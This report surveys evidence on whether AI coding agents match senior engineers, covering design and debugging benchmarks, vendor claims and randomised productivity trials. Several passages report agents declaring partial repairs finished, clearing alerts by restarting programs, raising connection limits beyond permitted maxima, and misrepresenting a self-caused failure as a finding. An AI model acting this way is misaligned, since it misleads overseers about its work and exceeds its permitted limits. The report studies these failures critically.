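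If the result holds up, an agent had matched senior engineers on a serious design task by June 2026, and newer models have come out since. But the result comes from one run per model on one codebase, and Every selected the run. Two graders gave Opus 4.7 scores of 29 and 38, so a difference of a few points isn't meaningful. Every also used the two human redesigns to calibrate the scoring.

The models also had different amounts of help. All of them got the same opening request. Every then told Fable 5 to build the rewrite and check every rule in its plan against the code and tests. Every told Opus 4.8 to remove the old code, which earns points in the scoring, but Opus 4.8 still scored 28 points less than Fable 5. GPT-5.5 worked from a plan that Opus 4.7 had written and scored 62.5, nearly twice Opus 4.7's own score. Much of the difference between models evidently came from how well they carried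 out a plan.

The opening request also settled the largest question, whether to rewrite the system, by describing the code as a mess and asking how the system would look if the team started again. Senior engineers often have to make that decision themselves, knowing that the old system contains years of fixes for problems nobody remembers. Fable 5 showed that it could plan and carry out a rewrite, but Every did not test whether it would have recommended one.

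### When the right change is no change

A simple way to test restraint is to give an agent a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed. The agent should try to reproduce the bug, see that it is gone and leave the code alone. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers applied the correct fix to each project, then gave the agent the original bug report.

Each model had 50 runs, and the models changed correct code in 60% to 90% of them. GPT-5 did best, submitting nothing in 40% of its runs. With so few runs, its true rate of needless edits could plausibly be from 46% to 74%, but even 46% is poor. The paper borrows two terms from medical testing: sensitivity, which is how often an agent fixes a bug that exists, and specificity, which is how often it notices that there is nothing to fix. Benchmarks like SWE-bench measure only sensitivity, since every task in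 them contains a real bug.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many reports are out of date. Suppose 10 out of 100 reports describe bugs that no longer exist, and an agent patches all 90 real bugs and 60% of the nonexistent ones. It produces 96 patches, six of which are unnecessary. Those six may do no visible harm, so a reviewer who runs the tests would accept them, and unnecessary code would gradually accumulate in the project.

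*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of the same ability, with 200 tasks that need no change, and reports what it calls an action bias in all five models tested. Telling agents to reproduce the bug before editing helped somewhat, but it also led them to stop too early when someone had fixed only part of the problem, because they concluded that the problem was gone.

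Suppose a colleague at the online shop has already corrected the website so that cancelled orders no longer appear as active, but the mobile app still shows them. An agent that follows the instruction checks the website, finds nothing wrong and closes the report. It has swapped one habit for another, when it needed to work out which parts of the system the report could apply to.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, and they may also be better at leaving code alone. Opus 5.5's second donation system shows that the problem still existed in autumn 2026, but one case cannot show how common it is. Rerunning these experiments on current models would take little effort, because the researchers already have the tasks.

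An out-of-date bug report is also the easiest kind of request to turn down, because an agent can check the facts by running the program. The shop's cache is harder to turn down because the page was slow, the cache would have worked as requested, and the case against it depended on what else was wrong and on years of upkeep. The seven sudo L7 tasks with blocking criteria for practical judgement probably come closest to testing this kind of decision, but they are too few to estimate how often agents would build the cache.

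### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models more directly by giving them its own employees' work and grading them as it would grade an employee. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help.

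*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standard on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch AI was content to hand the task over. At 65%, somebody still has to find and fix each mistake, and Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that the missing 35% may be the harder part.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why. In a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An engineer who mistakes a monitoring fault for a system fault makes the same kind of error.

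The average may understate how much of the work models can do, because Epoch AI removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts. Staff now partly automate that step. If a benchmark drops each task that models master, its results will always be mostly failures, however much of the work AI already does.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall ranking of models.

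These tasks are very different from senior engineering work. Only one of the five areas, building interactive data tools, is clearly software development, and its tasks did not involve years of old code or customers who would notice an outage. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at designing experiments or interpreting their results. This matches the pattern in software benchmarks, but it is supporting evidence at most because there were only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation.

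### Decisions that take years to judge

Cognition says that models still struggle to anticipate the long-term consequences of a change, based on its experience of building and selling a coding agent. None of the benchmarks, including FrontierCode, measures this ability. An attempt at sudo L7, for example, lasts at most five hours and is graded immediately afterwards.

These benchmarks judge design choices by the opinion of experienced people, not by what the choices lead to. A staff engineer decides in advance that a second donation system is a mistake, and the grader looks for that mistake. This is quite safe for a duplicated feature, because almost any engineer would agree. It is less safe when good engineers disagree, such as over whether to split a large program into several small ones. In those cases an agent would gain points for having learned the fashionable answer and lose them for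 an unusual choice, even if that choice would have served the company better.

The tests also hand the agent one request at a time. A senior engineer at the shop would have to decide whether to work on the slow orders page this week, when the payment system also needs work and two people are on leave. Refusing the product manager's request for a cache could lead to an argument, and the engineer might have to give way now to win a more important one later. A benchmark could include a list of competing projects, but its author would have to invent the consequences of postponing each one.

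Researchers could instead give an agent a company's repository and records as they stood in 2020, ask it to choose between the designs the company was considering, and compare its reasoning with what happened by 2026. They would learn how the design the company chose fared but could only guess about the others. They would also need private records, because a model trained on public accounts of what went wrong could recall the problems instead of predicting them.

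## Tests of debugging unfamiliar systems

Diagnosis is easier to test than most engineering judgement. An engineer who misdiagnoses an outage often finds out when it comes back, whereas a team may wait years to learn whether a design was good. Researchers can break a system on purpose, so that they know the cause, and see whether an agent finds it.

### An outage at the shop

At one o'clock on a Monday, the online shop's checkout stops working. Customers press the payment button and the page hangs. The engineer on call joined the company last week. A careful diagnosis might go like this:

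1. Gather the symptoms. The rest of the site works, but the checkout program's log is full of errors about being unable to get a database connection. The program has 50 connections. It should lend one to each order and take it back afterwards. It has been running since eight that morning, when the team released a new version.
2. Form rival hypotheses. There may be too many lunchtime customers for 50 connections. The database may have slowed down, so that each order keeps its connection for longer. Or the program may be failing to take some connections back.
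3. Choose an observation that separates them. Errors would rise in all three cases, so counting them is no help. But if customers or a slow database were to blame, the connections would be busy. The engineer finds that nearly all 50 are idle, and that the number on loan has climbed by ten an hour since eight. Only the third hypothesis fits.
4. Limit the damage. Restarting the program frees every connection and lets customers pay again. The engineer saves the list of idle connections first, because the restart will erase it. At ten an hour, the next outage is five hours away.
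5. Locate the fault. About ten customers an hour have been entering an expired discount code. In the new version, the code that rejects an expired discount exits before the line that gives the connection back.
6. Confirm the cause. On a test copy of the shop, the engineer enters an expired discount code, and the number of connections on loan rises by one and stays there. With the code corrected, it falls again.

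An engineer who stopped at the error message might have raised the limit from 50 connections to 300. Checkout would have worked and the alert would have cleared, but at ten lost connections an hour, the program would still run out after 30 hours. If the team releases a new version every weekday at 8 a.m., and each release restarts the program, nobody would notice the problem until 2 p.m. on Saturday, when the team would also have a week of other changes to check as possible causes.

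A SWE-bench task starts near the end of the debugging process, with a written report of the fault and a test for the repair. An agent can run that test as many times as needed, but every restart of a live checkout system interrupts customers and destroys evidence.

### Diagnosis from recorded data

Running systems record logs (messages from each program), metrics (measurements such as the number of connections in use) and traces (the path of one request from program to program). Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) gave models 68 gigabytes of these records, covering 335 failures in three companies' systems, and asked for the root cause of each. An answer counted only if every element was right. In January 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA Leaderboard* now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%, and the paper *DataTrace* (November 2026) says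 that even strong models still solve well under half of the cases.

In *ITBench*, Jha and colleagues (2025) found that their agents resolved 11.4% of the scenarios in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping systems running. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, worked with IBM to turn the benchmark into *ITBench-AA* (2026), a set of 59 recorded incidents on Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts programs across many servers. In one incident, customers cannot reach a website because a network rule blocks its front end.

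A model that misses any cause of an incident scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the percentage of its suspects that are actual causes, so naming the network rule and one unrelated program earns 50%. The best score was 47% in May. The current leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%. The rule is harsh on a model that names two suspects, one of them correct, because that answer would still help an engineer. But it penalises a real weakness, since models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their list of causes. This is why Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% with an average of 83 steps per incident, while GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31.

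A model can also identify the faulty service without working out how it caused the failure. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into systems and traced the effects forward, so they knew each link between the fault and the symptom. Across 500 cases, 11 leading models named at least one service that caused the failure 76.0% of the time, but connected it to the symptom by a correct path only 61.5% of the time. They found the exact set of causes in just 20.7% of cases. At the shop, an agent that blamed the checkout program without finding the expired discount codes would have the right service, but would most likely suggest restarting it.

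### Repairs on running systems

Three benchmarks let agents act on a live system, which they cannot do with a recording. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) graded the diagnosis and the repair separately, using a language model with a nine-question checklist for the diagnosis. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) graded only the repair, on tasks that mostly concern a large workplace chat system. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both agents and human database administrators on faults in PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

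| Benchmark | System | Faults | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Recorded | 335 | Every element of the cause | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Recorded | 500 | The exact set of causes | 20.7% (average of 11 models) |
| ITBench-AA | Recorded | 59 | All causes, with few false suspects | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SREGym | Live | 90 | Correct diagnosis and working repair | 60.7% (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) |
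| Incident-Arena | Live | 20 | Safe repair that lasts | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| DBA-Bench | Live | 106 | Safe repair | 17.9% (best agent), 93.4% (people) |

Incident-Arena tests the newest models and checks their repairs most strictly. Simulated customer traffic continues for three minutes after the agent finishes. The shop's 300 connections would easily pass that check, so Fu and colleagues also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and they fail any repair that damages data or changes settings outside the task's limits. With three attempts at each of 20 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score of 64.3% has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points.

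Across 3,000 attempts by ten models, the agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the attempts with usable records, they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of the attempts that did so passed. In about half of those that failed despite making every change, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still draining or duplicate records left by the fault remained. Most of the rest failed a safety check. In 38 attempts, the agent repaired a pool of database connections and then increased its size beyond the permitted maximum.

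Some of those failures depend on limits that another company might set differently, and the agents could not see the checks. The partial repairs are harder to excuse. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the reference repair in 595 attempts, declared the job finished in 549 of them, and passed 15. Moving models from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest more than doubled the cost and raised the pass rate by only 4.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

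In Clark and colleagues' tests of models released by spring 2026, agents whose first diagnosis was wrong still fixed the fault between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions. Sometimes the agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried another explanation, as a good engineer does. At other times it applied a familiar remedy for a familiar symptom. The researchers also report that an agent could "solve" eight of 18 repair problems in the original ITBench by restarting programs until the alert cleared.

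The table's only human score, the 93.4% that database administrators achieved in DBA-Bench, is far higher than the agents' scores. Chen and colleagues' agents used models up to GPT-5.5, which newer ones have overtaken, and each attempted each fault once. The size of the gap also depends on how well the administrators knew those databases. Even so, the human score is strong evidence that the faults were solvable. The agents reached the right diagnosis in 32.7% of runs but made a safe repair in only 12.4%, so in many runs they found the fault but didn't repair it safely.

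### Stopping at the first suspect

Every agent that Clark and colleagues tested treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure. When the researchers added harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting, Claude Code's rate of correct diagnoses fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. In some runs the agents found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it had nothing to do with the disturbance they were investigating. The agents failed at the third step of the shop's diagnosis, because they looked for support for one explanation instead of an observation that would distinguish between two.

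Agents also blame the component where a fault shows up instead of the one where it started. In a run described in *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), the agent reached the faulty service but didn't read its metrics, then went back to the service showing symptoms and blamed that. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) has a similar case from written incident reports. Users could not upload files because someone had changed a load balancer's settings, but a model blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database", which mostly repeated the symptom.

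Faults below the application level were especially hard. Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional read errors, and in the runs they describe, no agent examined the disk and all blamed the application's error handling. In another kind of problem, a brief surge makes requests time out, the program retries each request up to 30 times, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the surge ends. The agents could find the retry settings or the shortage of resources, but never connected the two. Claude Code succeeded at both diagnosis and repair 28.2% of the time on these newer kinds of problem, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks. Only 13 of the 90 problems are of the newer kinds.

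An agent may even explain an incident that is not happening. *Causely* (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex for the root cause of a non-existent incident, and Codex blamed a restart from 74 minutes earlier. Causely, the vendor that ran the study, sells software meant to prevent such errors, so it had reason to look for them, but the mistake resembles the patches that agents wrote for bugs somebody had already fixed.

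A good score on one system is also a poor predictor of the score on another. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, picked the diagnosis method that did best on a group of systems and tested it on a system outside that group. On up to five of 11 such systems, another method did better, and on one of them the chosen method scored 24.8 percentage points below the best. A company whose system resembles none of the benchmarks therefore has to run its own test.

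### Agents on call

The highest published figures from real incidents come from companies that sell the agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says that customers who tried its DevOps Agent before release reported "up to" 94% accuracy in finding root causes. That is the best result, so the typical one could be much lower. According to a summary of a company talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the agent succeeded on 86% of more than 1,000 of Amazon's own incidents. AWS also reports a figure of 86% for nine teams at Amazon Ads, but this is the share of tickets that received an automated analysis, whether or not it was correct. Those teams spent 58% less time investigating and resolved incidents 33% faster.

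These vendor figures may be accurate, and many everyday incidents are surely easier than a benchmark's. But a test can overstate an agent's ability if its data leaves out irrelevant signals. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested its agent on incidents its own engineers had labelled. At first, the recordings held only signals related to the cause. sysdesign-wiki's *Bits AI SRE evaluation platform* (2026) likens this to an open-book exam "with only the relevant pages". The agent did well on these recordings but worse in production, so Datadog added records from unrelated parts of the system.

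Users outside the vendors report more mixed results. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* found that the AWS agent gathered evidence very well but could confidently name the wrong cause. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of another diagnosis agent, on-call engineers at the industrial partner relied on the agent's diagnoses but routinely questioned its recommended repairs. That seems sensible, given how often agents diagnose a fault correctly and then mishandle it.

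In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes both the best and the worst of Claude's debugging. In one case, he asked Claude about a burst of errors on New Year's Eve. Claude traced them to an image-processing bug, noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and concluded that it was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed it as an ordinary bug.

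Claude also regularly misdiagnoses another kind of incident. When Anthropic's servers lose a cache of earlier calculations, they have to redo the work, so the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concludes that demand has grown and recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He could add that case to its instructions, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake elsewhere, and he thinks a new colleague would believe its diagnosis. Palcuie was speaking in March 2026, and newer models may do better. Still, he said that Claude could not take over on-call work and that his team was hiring, even though Anthropic would profit from a different answer.

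Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a counter-example. As opsbogus' *When AI builds itself, what's left for SRE/DevOps* retells it, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the servers. In about two hours, Claude isolated an obscure debugging setting, reproduced the crash and confirmed the fix, which would have taken a person two or three days. Claude fully diagnosed a live failure and included the confirmation step that agents often skip, but Anthropic probably chose a favourable example for its essay.

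An agent that is often wrong can still save time. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to diagnose an incident alone and 20 minutes to check an agent's diagnosis, which is right 60% of the time. The average falls to

20 + 0.4 × 120 = 68 minutes.

If each wrong diagnosis also misleads the engineer for an hour, the average rises to 92 minutes and the saving shrinks from 52 minutes to 28. Someone still has to be on call for the incidents the agent misdiagnoses.

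### Finding security flaws in unfamiliar code

The strongest evidence that AI can work in a large system it did not build comes from security. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using models from OpenAI and Google (*PHP rushes out emergency patches*, The Next Web, 2026). The case shows what people can find with the help of these models, but it does not test what an agent would find alone. PHP's code is also public, so the models may have seen it in training.

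Searching code for a known class of flaw suits AI better than explaining a live failure does. An auditor knows roughly what to look for, such as a program that accepts a length from an outside source without checking it and reads past the end of its memory. All the evidence is in the code, which doesn't change between readings. The auditor can usually confirm a suspected flaw by attacking a private copy of the program, and finding any serious flaw counts as a success.

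Repetition is therefore very powerful. If one pass over the code has a 2% chance of finding a flaw, and the passes are independent, 100 passes have a

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

chance of finding it at least once. A test attack can then separate the real flaw from the false alarms. A hundred diagnoses of the shop's outage would not help in the same way, because there is one outage to explain, some of the evidence disappears at the next restart, and nobody can try a hundred repairs on paying customers. The cause may not be in the code at all. It could be a failing disk, an expired certificate or a nightly export that has grown too large.

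However, the two kinds of work overlap more than this suggests. Failing to return a borrowed connection is a well-known type of fault. An agent told to search the shop's code for such faults might have found this one on Monday morning, before the release. Companies could avoid some diagnoses by paying for more audits, which agents make cheap. But audits cannot remove failures that arise only when healthy parts interact under load, such as the overload that retries sustained in Clark and colleagues' system.

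### A trial nobody has published

None of these studies compares current agents with senior engineers who are new to the same system, so it is unclear how much of a senior engineer's advantage comes from general skill at diagnosis and how much from years of experience with one system's failures. If it comes mostly from familiarity, companies could narrow the gap by giving agents better records of past incidents, but if it comes from general skill, they will have to wait for better models.

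In a useful trial, researchers would break a running system and give it to agents, to senior engineers who had never seen it, to the engineers who normally run it, and to junior engineers with an agent's help. They would record how long the service was down, whether the stated cause was right, and whether the fault came back a month later. This need not be expensive. Detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80% takes about 80 independent attempts per group. At two hours per attempt and $100 an hour, each group of people would cost $16,000. Clark and colleagues have made the code for their 90 broken systems public.

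## Controlled experiments with working developers

Most experiments on AI and software developers compare people who are allowed to use AI with people who are not, and do not test an AI agent working alone. Researchers randomly choose which developers, or which tasks, get AI. With enough developers or tasks, differences in skill and difficulty roughly even out, so any remaining gap between the groups is probably due to AI.

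### What randomising access measures

Many of these trials report the change in the time a task takes:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

If tasks take an average of 100 minutes without AI and 82 with it, the change is −18%. An engineer does the work in both groups, so the figure measures how much AI helps an engineer. To measure how well AI replaces engineers, a company would have to vary the number of engineers. For example, it could give similar projects to teams of five without agents and teams of four with them, then compare what the teams deliver over a year.

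The saving also applies only to the kind of task in the trial. If such tasks fill 30% of a 40-hour week, doing them in 18% less time frees about two hours. The trials do not show whether a company would use those hours to produce more or to employ fewer people, although an MIT Sloan article says one of the larger experiments represents a future in which employees move on to other projects.

### METR's 2025 trial

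In the best-known trial, AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR ran with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, most of which took up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

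AI can increase the number of lines of code or pull requests without increasing the amount of work completed, because developers may write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, but the extra lines could not make them look faster because the tasks were fixed in advance.

The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They predicted reasonably well how long each task would take, so they mainly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

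Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

One participant was the only active maintainer of a project that imitates much of a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript. He asked an agent to write a long series of similar tests. The agent ignored conventions that were visible in neighbouring files, and tested invented situations instead of the bugs that users had reported. He refined his instructions until it produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong in some strange way and he had to start a new session. He had forecast that the job would take one hour, and it took four hours and 20 minutes.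 It might have taken even longer by hand, which is why the trial needed many tasks. He also found steering the agent more engaging than typing out near-identical tests, which may help explain why the work felt faster than it was.

The trial found little evidence that the slowdown came from inexperience with the tool. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. One of the trial's authors, in a reply quoted on Willison's weblog, accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn and that the trial could not test this.

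The developers' knowledge of their own projects is a better-supported explanation for the slowdown. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well, and they reported that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. So the trial shows how early-2025 AI affected experienced engineers working on projects they knew well. It is weak evidence of how AI would affect the shop's new engineer facing a checkout outage in the first week. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

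As in the benchmarks, much of the judgement came before the timing started. The same trial at the shop would have timed only the small change to the accounts export.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

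METR distrusts these figures because of a selection effect. By late 2025 many developers used agents every day and did not want to risk working without them, so some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes four hours without AI. With AI, six of them take 3.8 hours each and the other four take one hour each. The developer submits only the first six to the trial, because each of the others would take three hours longer if it were randomly assigned to be done without AI. The measured saving is then 5%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 40 hours to 26.8, a saving of 33%.

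Several other problems affected the results:

- METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept tasks they would dislike.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they tended to abandon the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.
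- Some developers did other work while an agent ran. If the agent takes 50 minutes and the developer then reviews its code for ten, the task took an hour by the clock but only ten minutes of the developer's attention.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the withheld tasks might matter. It estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to about 20% under the assumption that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown unusually large gains. This is a deliberately generous guess based on the tasks METR did see, but even 20% would be too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to two.

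The trial could also overstate the benefit of AI, because developers who rely on agents may get slower at working without them. One developer in the trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If a task used to take two hours, and now takes two and a half without AI and two with it, a trial would show a 20% saving even though the developer is no faster than before.

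METR believes AI probably sped these developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning AI use by developer instead of by task. Assigning it by developer would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers that tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. But the answers are self-reported, and the 2025 trial showed that developers can be very wrong about their own speed, which is easier to judge than value.

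### Do seniors gain more than juniors?

The largest randomised comparison of junior and senior developers tested a much simpler tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers or teams early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed.

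Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. One reason for the wide range is that many developers who were offered Copilot didn't use it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, being offered Copilot raised pull requests by only 3.9%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The share of developers using it averaged about 18 percentage points higher in the group offered it. The estimated gain per user was therefore 3.9/0.18, or about 22%, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the error too.

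Accenture had run another experiment, but it ended when a layoff affected 42% of the participants. If Cui and colleagues include its incomplete data, the overall gain falls to 21%.

Only Microsoft supplied data on seniority. Across three measures of output, junior developers who used Copilot gained between 21% and 40%, and senior developers between 7% and 16%. The gap was widest for pull requests, where juniors gained 40% and seniors 7%. Even that is weak evidence that seniority matters, because a gap at least as large would appear about one time in eight if it made no difference. The difference is clearer when everyone who was offered Copilot is compared with everyone who was not. Juniors who were offered it completed 13% more pull requests, and seniors 8% fewer. But these figures depend on how many people used Copilot as well as how much it helped them, and juniors took it up more readily.

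Cui and colleagues also used the label "senior" loosely. They split developers into two groups by job level, and the upper group was so large that it probably included many people without a senior engineer's responsibilities. When they split developers by time at Microsoft instead, "long tenure" began somewhere between two and four years.

The number of pull requests is a particularly poor measure of senior developers' work, because they often review other people's code. If their junior colleagues produce 40% more pull requests, a senior who used to review ten a week now has 14. At half an hour each, that takes two extra hours a week. The juniors' count goes up, while the senior's stays the same or even falls, because reviewing leaves less time to write code.

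Other early evidence suggests modest effects for experienced developers. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used a ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment and found no systematic change in their overall output during the ban, though they got slightly less done on routine work such as resolving issues and debugging.

The advantage for juniors may not carry over to agents. Autocomplete mostly saves people from remembering or looking up how to write something, and experienced developers need that help less. Using an agent means telling it what to do and noticing when it does it badly, which is easier with experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people with more expertise in the subject of a coding session succeeded more often. This is consistent with experience helping, but people weren't randomly assigned, and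 succeeding more often doesn't mean they saved more time. Juniors probably gained more from autocomplete, based on the randomised evidence, but it is still unknown who gains more from agents.

### Why early and recent results differ

Published estimates range from a large speed-up to a slowdown, partly because the researchers studied different work. In an early laboratory experiment, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Thousands of programmers have published similar servers, and the participants did not have to fit their code into a large existing project.

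*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 14 productivity studies. It expressed each result as the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread between individuals. The combined effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. If performance follows a bell curve, 0.73 means that the average developer with AI does better than about 77% of developers without it, and 0.19 means about 58%. The company and open-source estimates did not differ significantly from zero, but with only three company studies and four open-source ones, a useful gain could easily have gone undetected. The developers' level of experience also made no significant difference, though the same caution applies.

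Maier and colleagues also found that the average effect stayed about the same as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, and they suggest that more capable models may not be the main source of productivity gains. Their finding only weakly supports this, because they added each new study to all the earlier ones, so a jump in the latest results would barely move the average. Their search also ended in 2025.

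Few of the studies tested agents. METR's participants used Cursor's agent as well as its chat, so *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) overstates the case when it says that every study in the literature it reviews examined autocomplete or conversational assistants. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI also tested an agent, according to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* They had 20 developers use both Copilot and an agent, in random order. Because the developers always had one of the two tools, that study can't show how much an agent adds to working without AI.

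The change between METR's two trials is more likely to come from better tools, because the design was nearly the same and ten of the developers took part in both. A fairly small improvement in reliability could turn a slowdown into a speed-up. Suppose asking AI for a piece of code and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and a usable answer saves 30 minutes of work. Each request then loses 1.8 minutes on average if 44% of the answers are usable, but saves three minutes if 60% are.

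However, the two trials' intervals overlap slightly, the returning developers may differ from the six who did not return, and lower pay and withheld tasks affected only the second trial. The second trial began in August 2025, so neither measures how much late-2026 agents speed people up. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools and should not be used to describe current ones.

### What developers learn when AI writes the code

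Juniors who use AI to finish tickets faster, without learning how the code works, may never become able to notice when an agent is wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers, over half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the whole solution on request. They all then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood the ideas, could read the code and could find errors in it.

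The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. They found no significant difference in average time, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it. The largest gap was on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which is practice for tasks like tracing the shop's lost database connections. The group without AI also scored higher at every level of experience.

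Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
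| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Developers who had AI write everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked it conceptual questions, and scored 26 points lower. But the groups were tiny, and developers chose their own approach. Those who asked conceptual questions might have learned more whichever approach they used, so the table does not show that telling juniors to ask such questions would close the gap.

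Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require people to formulate fewer questions than a chat assistant does, but they did not test this. They also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

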